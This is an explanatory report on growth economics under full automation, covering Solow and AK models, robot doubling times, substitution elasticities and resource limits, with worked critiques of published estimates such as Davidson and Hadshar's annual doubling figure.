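# Robot growth and economic growth when energy, materials and capital are limited

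## The growth model and the assumption that resources do not run short

Economists explain long-run growth with models in which an economy's output depends on its machines and workers. An economy can add machines by investing part of its output, but it cannot add workers that way, and in the standard model this difference determines how fast everything else can grow. Full automation, in which machines can do every task needed to make more machines, would remove the difference. The number of robots could then grow exponentially, and since the early 2000s a small number of economists and AI researchers have tried to work out how fast. In this report, "robots" means all machines that do physical work in place of people, humanoid or not, and the computers that direct them.

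### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate g is a continuously compounded yearly rate. A stock that starts at N reaches N × e^(gt) after t years. Its doubling time is (ln 2)/g, or about 0.69/g years.

| Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time | Increase over one year | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 23 years | 3% | 1.35 times |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 11% | 2.7 times |
| 0.35 | 2 years | 42% | 33 times |
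| 0.69 | 1 year | about 100% | about 1,000 times |
| 1.4 | 6 months | about 300% | about 1.2 million times |

The first row is roughly the pace of the world economy today. At that pace, the continuous growth rate and the yearly percentage are almost equal, so people use them interchangeably. At high speeds they differ. Someone who reads a forecast of "70 percent a year" as a continuous rate of 0.70 will get a doubling time of one year. If the forecaster meant that the economy ends each year 70 percent larger, the continuous rate is 0.53 and the doubling time is 1.3 years.

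### Why growth stops in the Solow model

The standard model goes back to 1956 and to the economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*. His economy makes a single good, which people can either consume or install as capital. Output Y depends on the stock of capital K (machines, buildings, infrastructure) and on the number of workers L. People save a fixed share s of output, and all of their saving becomes new capital. Solow counted output after making good the year's wear and tear. Textbooks usually show that wear separately, as a share δ of the capital stock lost each year, which gives

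growth rate of capital = s × (Y/K) − δ

The result then depends on how Y/K, the output per unit of capital, changes as capital accumulates. Solow assumed constant returns to scale, so doubling both capital and workers doubles output. Adding capital alone, however, brings diminishing returns. A second lathe lets a machinist make somewhat more, but a fifth mostly sits unused.

In the common formula Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), for example, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent. Suppose the workforce stays at 1, people save a quarter of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows at 20 percent per year when it equals 1, 11 percent at 2, 5 percent at 4, and just over 1 percent at 8. At about 11.2 it stops growing, because all saving goes to replacing what wears out.

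Saving more raises output but does not keep it growing. If the same people save half of their output, capital climbs to about 32 and output levels off 41 percent higher than before. If the workforce grows, capital and output end up growing as fast as the number of workers, so output per person stays constant. Output per person keeps rising only if technology keeps improving, so that the same machines and workers produce more each year. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) stressed that the permanent growth rate of output per unit of labour does not depend on the saving rate.

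Solow's 1956 paper included an exception, in which capital can replace labour fairly easily. Output per unit of capital still falls as capital accumulates, but only towards a floor above zero. If the saving rate multiplied by that floor exceeds the growth rate of the workforce, capital per worker and output per worker rise for ever, even without improvements in technology.

### What changes when the economy can build its workers

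In a footnote to the same paper, Solow explained why his results differed from an earlier theorem in which every commodity helps to produce every other. "Here capital cannot be used to produce labor," he wrote. This is no longer true under full automation, because capital can then be used to produce robots that do the work of labor.

The simplest model of what follows appears in a review by the economists Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They let machines and people do the same work, so that output is just the sum of what each contributes:

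Y = AK + BL

Here B is what a worker produces and A has a concrete meaning, "how many machines a machine can build per year." Once the machines' contribution dwarfs the workers', output per unit of capital is simply A, and the stock of machines grows at

g = sA − δ

No term in that expression shrinks as K grows. Returns to extra machines used to diminish because each one had to share a limited number of operators. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give this as the reason the stock of machines has not already exploded: human labour has always complemented machines, so its scarcity has always limited their growth. When the economy can build an operator with each lathe, the fifth lathe is as useful as the first.

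Capital can drive growth by itself even if machines are not perfect substitutes for people. This depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another as their relative prices change. An elasticity above 1 is enough, provided that people save enough and machines replicate faster than they wear out. In Solow's exceptional case the elasticity is 2. Trammell and Korinek put it at no more than 1 for capital and labour today, which is why rich countries have had to rely on technology that raises workers' productivity by about 2 percent a year.

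The growth rate depends strongly on the share of output that the economy reinvests. Suppose a machine can build half a machine a year and a tenth of all machines wear out annually. If the economy reinvests everything, the stock of machines grows at 0.40 per year and doubles in 1.7 years. If it reinvests half, the stock grows at 0.15 per year and doubles in 4.6 years. If it reinvests only a fifth, the stock does not grow.

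So the long-run growth rate depends on the saving rate, unlike in Solow's model. The theory Solow set out to replace, due to Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, implied that a country with surplus labour could double its growth by doubling its saving. Solow recalled in the lecture that he had found this implausible. He was right about an ordinary economy, but one that manufactures its own workers has surplus labour for as long as it keeps building them. In the example just given, doubling the reinvested share from a half to the whole more than doubles the growth rate, because the rate of wear subtracted from growth stays the same.

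### The constant growth rate and its defence

Forecasts of an automated economy often start from a still simpler version of this model, in which each robot makes a fixed number of robots a year, so the number of robots grows at a constant rate. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the institute Forethought, state that with constant robot technology, robots and other machines that do physical work multiply at a constant rate, "ignoring resource constraints for simplicity." They tentatively put the first doubling time at around a year. Better technology would shorten the doubling time, since robots that are twice as easy to make multiply twice as fast.

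The model's growth rate depends on the assumption that resources do not run short. At a growth rate of 0.69 per year, a thousand robots become about a million in ten years and a billion in twenty. For the rate to hold, the billionth robot has to be as easy to build as the thousandth, with ore as rich, electricity as cheap and factories as readily available. Fixed technology does not guarantee any of these conditions, because it determines how many kilograms of copper go into a robot but not what the copper costs to mine.

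Solow himself acknowledged that constant returns to scale amounts to assuming that the economy has no scarce resource, such as land, that investment cannot increase. He thought the theory could still apply to a country with empty land, as long as farmers could clear new fields "at essentially constant cost." The constant-growth forecast needs the same condition to hold for copper.

In a footnote, Davidson and Hadshar defend leaving out resource bottlenecks. They argue that such bottlenecks have never capped growth in GDP (the total value of what an economy produces in a year), because people have used materials more efficiently, substituted one for another and become better at mining. They see no reason for this pattern to break just as robots overtake human workers, and they cite peak oil and the "population bomb" among the predictions of scarcity that have made economists wary of such claims.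 They also point out that the human body is a highly capable worker made mostly of carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and other common elements, so at the limit of technology, energy rather than any rare material should restrict the number of robots. They estimate that world energy use could grow a thousandfold or more. They present all this as a guess, accept that resources could still be a bottleneck along the way, and call the question important for further research.

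The example of the body only weakly supports this simplification. It shows what some future technology might achieve, while the constant growth rate assumes today's technology, and today's robots are built of steel, copper and aluminium. Much of the historical argument has the same problem, because more efficient use and better mining are improvements in technology, which the model holds constant. Substitution is a stronger argument, since engineers already know how to replace copper with aluminium in many electrical uses. The footnote makes a reasonable case that an economy whose technology keeps improving would find ways around shortages, but the sentence it is meant to support describes an economy whose technology stays the same.

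One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, disputed its account of history. For most of the human past, the reader argued, populations lived at the limit of what their land could feed, and with endless good land they would surely have grown faster. Resources have never put a hard cap on GDP, but neither has anything else, since GDP is still growing. The lack of a cap so far is not enough to dismiss resource limits, because the same argument would dismiss every other possible bottleneck too.

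One of the authors replied that they had meant a stronger claim. For the past few hundred years, societies have spent only a minority of GDP on obtaining raw materials. If materials were limiting output, spending on them would grow until it crowded out all other spending. The author accepted that this argument was general and thought that was fair, because after such a long period of growth, sceptics should have to explain why a bottleneck would appear now. But the author also granted that raw materials are probably hard to replace, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. In that case, the scarcer input takes a growing share of income as the rest of the economy expands. The small share spent on materials today is therefore good evidence about an economy of today's size, but much weaker evidence about one a thousand times larger.

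The reader judged the risk of a resource bottleneck from how much the economy has already grown. Output has risen by four or five factors of ten since about 10,000 years ago, so a bottleneck within the next factor of ten would be surprising. The reader put the chance of one within the next three factors of ten below one half, but would not be especially surprised by it. This seems the right way to use the history. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings and thousandfold growth takes about ten, so an economy that doubles every year would in a little over three years outgrow the range where a bottleneck would be surprising, and in about ten years it would be a thousand times larger.

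### Reproducible inputs, fixed resources and four limits

A forecaster who accounts for resources has to distinguish reproducible inputs from fixed resources. The economy can make more of a reproducible input, such as factories, robots or solar panels, by investing. The supply of a fixed resource, such as land or the sunlight reaching the Earth, does not rise with investment.

Equipment needs and fixed resources slow growth in different ways. Suppose a robot produces goods worth 1.4 robots a year, but only with equipment that costs as much as three robots. Adding a robot to the workforce then takes four robots' worth of output, and the growth rate falls from 1.4 to 0.35 per year, ignoring wear. The economy doubles every two years instead of every six months. But because robots can also build the equipment, the rate stays at 0.35 however large the economy becomes. With a fixed resource, the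 rate falls as the economy grows, because more robots share the same supply. Trammell and Korinek point out that the mathematics is then Solow's again, with land in place of labour.

Four limits matter for a forecast. The first is other capital, meaning the factories, machine tools, roads and power lines that robots work with, all of which can be reproduced. Materials are only partly reproducible. The amount of metal in the ground is fixed, but companies can build more mines, and they can usually get another tonne by digging deeper or processing poorer rock. The cost of each tonne gradually rises, and growth slows long before anything runs out.

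Energy also depends on both capital and a fixed resource, but the two limit growth at very different times. Power stations, panels and grids are capital, so an economy that doubles every year has to double them every year. The sunlight falling on the Earth is fixed, but people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it, according to Trammell and Korinek.

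The last limit is consumption, which applies even when resources are plentiful, because the economy cannot reinvest what people consume. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example of automated factories that could double their own number every two years. If a quarter of the factories make other goods instead, doubling takes about two and a half years.

Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) is the fullest attempt to put numbers on all of these. It uses US input-output tables, the official record of what each industry buys from every other. Binder first computes how fast the economy could grow if labour were free and all output were reinvested. He then adds the cost of robots and computers, assumes mining gets harder, replaces fossil fuels with an electric grid, accounts for construction time, and finally lets people consume part of the output.

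## Linking the growth of robots to the growth of the whole economy

Before adding any of these limits, a forecaster has to work out how a growing number of robots affects the whole economy. Robots work alongside people and use other capital, and both may grow far more slowly than the robots do. The growth rates of robots and output can therefore differ widely for years.

### A Solow model with robots

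Solow's model needs only one change, which is to count robots as workers:

Y = A × K^α × (L + bR)^(1−α)

K is now all capital except robots, L is the number of people at work and R is the number of robots. One robot does the work of b people, so L + bR is total work, counted in human workers. A is the level of technology. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of other capital, roughly one third in rich countries. In *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, Prettner (2017) showed that growth in a model of this kind can continue forever without technological progress.

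With technology and the number of people fixed, taking logarithms and differentiating gives the growth rate of output:

g_Y = α × g_K + (1−α) × φ × g_R

Here g_K and g_R are the growth rates of other capital and of robots, and φ = bR/(L + bR) is the robots' share of all work. Growth in the number of robots raises total work in proportion to this share. If robots do 1 percent of all work, doubling their number raises the total by 1 percent.

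Suppose α is one third, other capital grows at 3 percent a year, and the number of robots doubles every year, which is a continuous growth rate of 0.69 a year.

| Years | Robots' share of all work | Growth rate of output (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.015 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.045 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.12 |
| 6.6 | 50% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.43 |

Slow economic growth is poor evidence that robots are multiplying slowly. Without robots, output would grow at 1 percent a year. At the start, a robot stock that doubles annually raises that to about 1.5 percent, a difference that an ordinary recession would hide. Less than seven years later, the robot stock is still doubling annually, but output is growing at a continuous rate of 24 percent a year. The period of slow growth lasts longer if robots start with a smaller share of the work. If they do one ten-thousandth of all work today, they need nearly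 seven years of annual doubling to reach 1 percent.

### Why robots cannot keep outrunning other capital

The last row of the table describes an odd economy in which the number of robots has risen about a thousandfold in ten years, but other capital has risen by only 35 percent. Humans and robots together do 11 times as much work as before, but output is only 5.5 times as high. Each worker, human or robot, has about an eighth of the equipment that a worker had at the start.

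Investors would stop buying robots before things got that far. By year ten, the output added by one more robot has halved, while the output added by one more unit of other capital has quadrupled, so anyone with money to invest would build workplaces for the existing robots instead. Even investors who insisted on buying robots would run out of money. Once robots do nearly all the work, output in this example grows at no more than 0.47 per year while the number of robots grows at 0.69, so the cost of buying them doubles as a share of output about every three years. It would soon exceed total output.

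Prettner assumed that a fixed share of saving goes into robots and found that one share gives the fastest long-run growth. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, objected that robots and other capital must earn the same return, because savers do not care which they own. They argued that this invalidates Prettner's main results. They also found that the model greatly overestimates the fall in labour's share of US income over the previous 50 years.

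Endless growth is still possible under their correction, but the split of saving between robots and other capital can no longer be chosen freely. If the two cost the same and wear out equally fast, equal returns lead in the long run to a robot share of 1 − α, which is also the share that maximizes growth. When α is one third, that means two thirds of saving goes into robots. An economy that put in only a fifth would eventually produce 40 percent less per unit of capital. A forecaster who picks one growth rate for robots and another for factories is assuming that investors pass up that much output.

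### The long run and the AK result

If a robot costs the same as a unit of other capital, total capital is simply Z = K + R. Trammell and Korinek work out what happens when investors split it efficiently, so that the last unit adds as much output in one use as in the other. In the notation used here, output becomes

Y = a × (Z + L/b)

where a is a constant that depends on A, α and b. The term L/b is the number of robots it would take to do all the people's work. As in the simplest model, the people's contribution becomes negligible as capital grows, so output is proportional to total capital and

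g = s × (Y/Z) − δ = sa − δ

where s is again the saving rate and δ the rate of wear. This is the AK result, after the formula Y = AK that economists use for such an economy. Robots, other capital and output all grow at the one rate, a path called balanced growth.

Wages stop rising on this path because people compete with robots whose cost is fixed. Wages are also constant in *Automation and Economic Growth in a Task-based Neoclassical Growth Model*, by Ikeshita, Uchida and Nakamura, but for a different reason. In their model, producers automate one task after another as capital accumulates, which makes total output proportional to capital and keeps wages from rising.

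The table shows how the economy approaches balanced growth, using the numbers from an earlier example. A unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, people save half of output, and a tenth of capital wears out each year, so the long-run growth rate is 0.15 a year. Total capital is measured as a multiple of the cost of replacing every worker with robots.

| Years | Total capital | Robots' share of all work | Growth rate of robots | Growth rate of output |
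|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 6% | 3.4 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 10 | 86% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 100 | 99% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Robots multiply very quickly at first only because there are so few of them. Their growth rate then falls by more than 90%, even though nothing has run short.

The number of robots and the economy grow at the same rate only when robots already do nearly all the work and other capital has caught up with them. The common error is to use the growth rate of robots as the growth rate of the economy. In year one, the number of robots would be doubling every ten months, but output would be doubling every three and a half years, and would later slow to a doubling every 4.6 years.

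The need for other capital also weakens the effect of cheaper robots. Halving the cost of robots raises output per unit of capital by a factor of only 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, because factories cost as much as before. The growth rate of robots therefore no longer doubles, even if wear is ignored. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same structure to calculate how cheap a machine worker must be for the economy to grow by more than 30 percent a year. With technology fixed and wear ignored, the maximum cost is $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. This is about $15,000 if people save a fifth of output and about $56,000 if they save half.

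Their own estimate of about $15,000 for a machine worker covered only computing and electricity. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses $30,000 as an illustrative price for a humanoid robot produced in the same volumes as cars. Adding one such robot body per machine worker raises the cost to $45,000, and the economy would have to save about 43 percent of output to pass the same threshold.

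### When investors start building robots

The AK result applies only if investors want robots. Trammell and Korinek show that investors begin to build robots once capital per worker exceeds a threshold, which is α/((1−α)b) in the notation used here. If α is one third, this threshold is half the cost of the robots that could replace one worker.

Rich countries have a lot of capital per worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, which is about $424,000 per worker. By this rule, a robot that could do everything an average worker does would be worth building at any price below about $850,000, provided that it lasted as long as other capital and cost nothing to run. A real robot would wear out sooner than an office building and use electricity, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above the prices that makers of humanoid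 robots are aiming for. Investors are held back because no one can yet sell them a robot with those abilities.

Trammell and Korinek conclude more generally that if someone could build machines that do all work at some cost, however high, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable, even if they never improve. But this requires wages to keep rising. In Solow's economy with fixed technology, capital per worker levels off, possibly below the threshold at which the machines become profitable.

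Sriket (2026), in *Automation and Growth in the Solow Model*, found that such an economy can end up with no robots, a limited number of them, or endless growth, depending on its saving rate and technology. With the numbers behind the last table, if people save less than about 7 percent of output, capital levels off before robots become profitable. If they save between 7 and 20 percent, investors build some robots, but eventually all new saving goes to replacing worn-out capital. Above 20 percent, the economy never stops growing. Near that boundary, a small change in saving can switch the economy between stagnation and exponential growth, which is a reason to distrust forecasts that fall close to it.

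### When robots replace people imperfectly

The model so far assumes that one robot does the work of b people, however many robots there are. But people may keep some advantage over robots, in which case the elasticity of substitution between the two determines how much extra robots can increase output. The growth formula still holds if φ is the robots' share of employers' total spending on robot rent and wages. If robots and people are perfect substitutes, this equals the robots' share of the work itself.

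Suppose robots and people each account for half at first, and the number of robots then rises a hundredfold while the number of people stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in total work | Robots' share of pay for work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 50-fold | 99% |
| 2 | 30-fold | 91% |
| 1 | 10-fold | 50% |
| 0.5 | Just under 2-fold | 1% |

With an elasticity of substitution above 1, φ rises towards 100 percent and the AK result holds in the long run, though the growth rate differs somewhat. People are better off than under perfect substitution because robots complement them slightly, so wages keep rising with output.

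Below 1, φ falls as robots multiply. Robots become so plentiful relative to people that another one adds almost nothing to output, and growth ends, as in Solow's original model. A forecaster in this situation could predict the number of robots correctly and still be wrong about the economy by a factor of 25.

When the elasticity is 1, φ stays constant. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) uses this case for an economy in which computers do all cognitive work but humans always do some of the physical tasks. If physical tasks account for half of output and computing power grows at 0.20 per year, output grows at 0.10 per year. But the paper takes the growth of computing power as given. If the economy has to pay for its computers out of its own output, computing power cannot grow faster than output indefinitely. With fixed technology and a fixed workforce, both growth rates then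 fall to zero.

Better technology would keep such an economy growing, and automation would amplify the effect. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give the long-run growth rate as the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that still goes to labour. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 1.5 percent when labour receives two thirds of income and by 20 percent when it receives a twentieth.

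The elasticity can also differ between industries. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can make machines without help, but people remain necessary for making consumer goods. If consumption has the form K^α × L^(1−α), again with α at one third, and machines double every year, consumption grows at 0.23 per year, a third of the rate for machines. If people and machines are harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes, consumption grows even more slowly. Binder therefore forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP. He argues that whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters does not affect how fast factories can build more factories. That argument is sound for an industrial sector, but it would be a mistake to read his annual doubling as a forecast of living standards.

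### When some tasks stay human

Aghion and colleagues model production as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. The scarcest tasks limit output, however much the economy produces of the others, so Aghion and colleagues call this a "weak link" production function. If automation stops at 95 percent of tasks, adding machines raises output only towards a ceiling.

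Growth can continue even if automation is never complete. If engineers automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, people concentrate on the shrinking number of tasks left and get more done in each. Output then grows at a constant rate. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, growth settles at about 2 percent a year and labour still earns around two thirds of income, even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent. On this view, extensive automation is compatible with the slow, steady growth of the past century.

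Annual doubling would take much faster automation. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, engineers would have to automate about 30 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, they would have to automate half of the remaining tasks each year. However fast automation is, it cannot push growth above sa − δ, because the economy still has to build the machines. Aghion and colleagues note that when automation outpaces investment by enough, their model turns into the AK case. The slower of the two processes, automating tasks or accumulating capital, sets the rate of growth.

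The long-run growth rate therefore depends on how well robots replace people and on whether technology improves, as well as on saving.

| How robots replace people | Technology fixed | Technology improves steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly, or with an elasticity above 1 | Constant growth at sa − δ, if people save enough | Growth rate keeps rising |
| With an elasticity of 1 | Growth fades to zero | Constant growth, faster the less income goes to labour |
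| With an elasticity below 1, or with essential tasks that stay human | Growth fades to zero | Constant growth at a rate that technology sets, as in Solow's model |

The growth rate keeps rising in the top right-hand case because better technology raises *a*, the output of each unit of capital. Aghion and colleagues give the growth rate as the rate at which technology improves plus *sa* − *δ*. In the running example, technology improves by 2 percent a year and growth starts at 17 percent a year. After 35 years, *a* has doubled and growth has reached 42 percent a year.

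### Whether freed workers can fill the remaining tasks

Binder accepts that some tasks may be hard to automate but thinks this matters less than it seems, because people replaced by robots elsewhere can move to those tasks. If one task in twenty still needs humans, he argues, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers.

The arithmetic holds even on the harshest assumption, that no amount of other work can make up for a missing human task. A robot that cannot do that task can still take over other work and free a person to do it. Robots therefore act as perfect substitutes for people, and the AK result applies unchanged, until everyone is doing the one task robots cannot do. The economy then does 20 times as much work as people alone could do, and robots do 19 twentieths of it. For the US labour force, that means robots equal to about three billion workers, with a proportionate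 amount of other capital.

If other work can partly make up for the human task, the ceiling is higher. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for this ceiling gives the square of twenty, a 400-fold increase, when the elasticity is 0.5. Growth slows well before output reaches that level. Once everyone is working on the human task, a further twentyfold increase in robots raises output about tenfold, assuming that other capital keeps pace. The next twentyfold increase less than doubles it. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in the US run from 0.45 to 0.87, which give ceilings from about 230-fold to ten billion-fold. The upper figure is meaningless because, as Erdil and Besiroglu warn, the formula assumes unlimited machine work on every automated task. Twentyfold is a more useful number because it does not depend on the elasticity.

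How far production can grow depends on whether the freed workers can do the remaining job. Trammell and Korinek point out that a skill other workers cannot acquire acts like a fixed resource. If the remaining task is repairing high-voltage transformers, a laid-off accountant does not relieve the shortage. If only one worker in four can learn the task, production can grow fivefold instead of twentyfold. At one doubling a year, that takes a little over two years instead of a little over four. The figure of one in twenty is itself only an illustration. Erdil and Besiroglu say they have no good information about what fraction of tasks humans would still do.

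Binder adds that by the time production has grown twentyfold, people will probably have found out how to automate the last tasks. They may well, with so many more machines and so much to gain, but this step assumes that technology improves, while the rest of his calculation holds it fixed. The remaining tasks would also be the ones engineers had failed to automate for the longest. Similarly, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects large gains to arrive late because growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. If tasks cannot substitute for one another, an economy that has used up its spare workers can keep doubling every year only if the human share of tasks halves every year, from one in twenty to one in forty and then to one in eighty.

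## Estimating the doubling time with resources left out

The long-run growth rate, sa − δ, depends on *a*, the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. No one has run a fully automated economy, so a forecaster has to infer *a* from today's factories or from the price of a robot. Davidson and Hadshar do both in an appendix to *The Industrial Explosion*. They imagine robots that can do all physical work with today's physical technology, directed by an unlimited supply of AI systems, and ask how soon the number of robots would double.

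### The value of factories and what they add

The method they trust more compares the value of manufacturing capital with the value it adds each year. Value added is what a factory sells minus what it buys from other firms. In 2022, US manufacturers owned about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value. At that rate, they take 5.4/2.6, or about 2.08, years to add as much value as their capital is worth.

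The note gives both sums in billions, and its summary table inverts the ratio, showing value added divided by capital. The result of about two years is still correct.

### Payback time and doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar read the two years as a doubling time. Strictly, it is a payback time, the time a piece of capital needs to produce as much as went into building it. Doubling is quicker, because new machines start earning before the old ones have paid for themselves. Suppose a firm owns 100 machines with a payback time of one year. In the first month they earn enough for the firm to buy about eight more. With 108 machines, it can buy nine in the second month, and the total passes 200 during the ninth month instead of at the end of the twelfth.

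If owners reinvest continuously and nothing wears out, a payback time of P years gives a growth rate of 1/P, and therefore

doubling time = P × ln 2

So US manufacturing capital would double in 1.4 years if machines didn't wear out. Value added includes no deduction for wear, so the growth rate is actually 1/P − δ, where δ is the depreciation rate, and doubling takes longer.

| Payback time | Doubling time without wear | Doubling time if a tenth of capital wears out each year |
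|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.5 months | 3.6 months |
| 1 year | 8 months | 9 months |
| 2.08 years | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 5 years | 3.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 10 years | 6.9 years | Never |

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a two-year doubling time for US manufacturing is close to right only because they left out both compounding and wear, whose effects nearly cancel when the payback time is two years. With a payback time of five months, wear hardly matters, and with one of ten years, it stops growth altogether.

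### From two years to one

Davidson and Hadshar then make several adjustments. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they consider the effect small because the most ambitious builders finish sooner. The ratio also leaves out labour, which is very roughly half of the cost of producing capital. They expect robots to cost less than people, and automated factories to more than offset the added cost by running day and night. They also think AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. These adjustments bring their estimate to about one year or less.

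They do not show the arithmetic, but most of the numbers for it are in their appendix. Suppose half of value added pays for labour, and a $100,000 robot does twice the work of a $40,000-a-year labourer in the same hours. If plants keep their present hours, manufacturers need about 16 million robots, worth $1.6 trillion. If everything runs day and night, each robot does three times as much. Output might then rise by 40 percent, roughly how much faster Binder estimates US industry could grow if it ran around the clock with realistic downtime.

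If new capital takes τ years to build, the growth rate g solves g × e^(gτ) = 1/P, because the investment in capital that enters service today came from the smaller economy of τ years ago. Each row of the table adds a change to those in the rows above it, except the last row, whose change replaces the one in the row before. The table does not account for wear.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
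| Plant only | 1.4 years |
| Robots replace people, with present hours | 1.9 years |
| Plants and robots run day and night | 1.2 years |
| New capital waits half a year before it starts work | 1.5 years |
| AI management doubles output | 10 months |
| AI management quadruples output instead | 7 months |

The gain from operating at night outweighs the cost of robots, as Davidson and Hadshar expected. Construction time has little effect only while growth is slow. If AI management quadrupled output, the doubling time would be three and a half months without construction time, and six months of construction would nearly double that.

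Without better management, the doubling time is about a year and a half, or 1.8 years if a tenth of capital wears out annually. The estimate of one year or less therefore depends on the gain from AI management, the least certain number in the calculation. Davidson and Hadshar derive this gain from productivity differences that exist today. The best workers in a firm produce one and a half to two times as much as the average, and the best-run firms about three times as much. Multiplying the two would give a factor of six, which they reduce because new factories are hard to build quickly. But the comparison between workers measures output per worker, and the doubling time depends on output per machine. For example, if a furnace needs eight hours to harden a part, a faster machinist adds little to the output of the equipment.

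### The price of a robot and the value of its work

The other method starts from a single robot. US manual labourers earn about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar multiply this by three because a robot can work day and night, and by two because a robot directed by AI would match the most productive people. Its labour is then worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce commercially. A $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months, a $30,000 robot in six and a half weeks, and a $150,000 robot in seven and a half months.

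A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives almost the same result. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume a $100,000 robot, but theirs replaces a worker on $50,000 a year and works about five times the hours, so it brings in $250,000 a year. Deducting $25,000 a year for electricity, computing, maintenance and other wear leaves $225,000, which pays back the price of the robot in just over five months. The agreement adds little confidence, because both estimates use the same robot price and multiply a US wage by five or six.

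MacAskill and Moorhouse call this something like a "soft lower bound" on how fast robots could multiply. With returns that high, outsiders would invest heavily, and robot makers could expand without waiting for their own profits. The argument is good for the early years, when robots are a small part of the economy and their makers can draw on savings from the rest of it. It stops working once robots and their factories make up most of the economy, because no outside investors remain.

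Davidson and Hadshar themselves think five months is too short, partly because the price of a robot includes only rent for the factory that makes it. That rent is low because the owner spreads the cost of the building and machines over about ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories has to double too. Manufacturers must then pay for a new factory in one year instead of ten, which makes the factory cost per robot about ten times higher.

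With a doubling time of two years, the charge is only five times higher. Two years is 4.8 times as long as five months, so the robots would by then have produced slightly too little to cover it. Davidson and Hadshar say the robots would have produced six times as much as in five months, which would be enough.

This comparison is too pessimistic, however, because it treats the whole price of a robot as factory rent. If rent makes up a fifth of the price, a robot and its share of new factories cost about $263,000, which the robot earns in 1.1 years. If rent makes up a third, payback takes 1.3 years. It would take two years only if the price were all rent.

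Building faster also costs more. To double the number of robots in five months, builders would have to finish factories in weeks, which Davidson and Hadshar estimate is 50 times today's speed. They doubt anyone could do this without better technology. They think the extra cost would be small at a two-year doubling time, so they lengthen their estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because as much as half the cost of building a robot may be for human mental work that AI could take over.

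The one-year estimate applies to their imaginary economy. In the real world, they add, people would help build the first robots and firms could convert existing factories, both of which should speed up the early doublings. Yet the appendix ends with an initial doubling time of "a few years, rather than months or decades," while the main text says about a year. Forecasters who cite the note should say which figure they are using.

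### Why a robot pays back faster than the economy doubles

A wage measures what a worker adds to a workplace that already exists. In the day-and-night calculation above, manufacturers need about 7.6 million robots for $5.4 trillion of plant, so each $100,000 robot works with about $700,000 worth of buildings and machines. Together they add $480,000 of value a year and pay for themselves in 1.7 years. Even if robots were free, payback would take 1.5 years. The five-month figure applies to an investor who puts one more robot into a factory that someone else has already paid for.

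The gap between payback time and doubling time is even wider in Binder's estimates. His robot costs $30,000 and works all 8,760 hours of the year at $30 an hour, so its labour is worth about $260,000 a year. It pays for itself in six weeks, but his industry-by-industry estimate has the economy taking about a year to double.

The factory-value method is therefore the better starting point, because it includes the plant. But it covers only the plant that manufacturers own. They also depend on power stations, mines, ports and roads, and what they pay for these services does not count as value added. To check how much this matters, a forecaster can divide the whole economy's capital by its GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $70 trillion for US capital and a 2022 GDP of about $26 trillion give a payback time of 2.7 years and a doubling time of 1.9 years before accounting for wear. That is probably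 too slow for a robot economy, since the $70 trillion includes capital that robots would not need, such as houses.

### What market prices hide

Both methods use market prices to add up things that differ physically. The $2.6 trillion of value added includes medicines and breakfast cereal as well as machine tools. A forecaster who treats all of it as potential new capital assumes that food and drug companies could switch to making machinery and earn as much as before. But some of the value of a patented medicine comes from the patent, which would not help a company make machinery.

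Official statistics also subtract wear from the value of capital. A press halfway through its life may be recorded at half the price of a new one, even though it stamps nearly as many parts. An economy that doubles every year or two has to buy most of its presses new, so adding capacity costs more than the recorded value of the same amount of existing capacity.

Construction delays would also become more expensive. Binder points out that at an interest rate of 5 percent, a two-year delay adds only about 10 percent to the effective cost of capital. But a payback time of 2.08 years implies a growth rate of 0.48 per year, and if the same money could grow at that rate elsewhere, a two-year delay would multiply the cost by 2.6.

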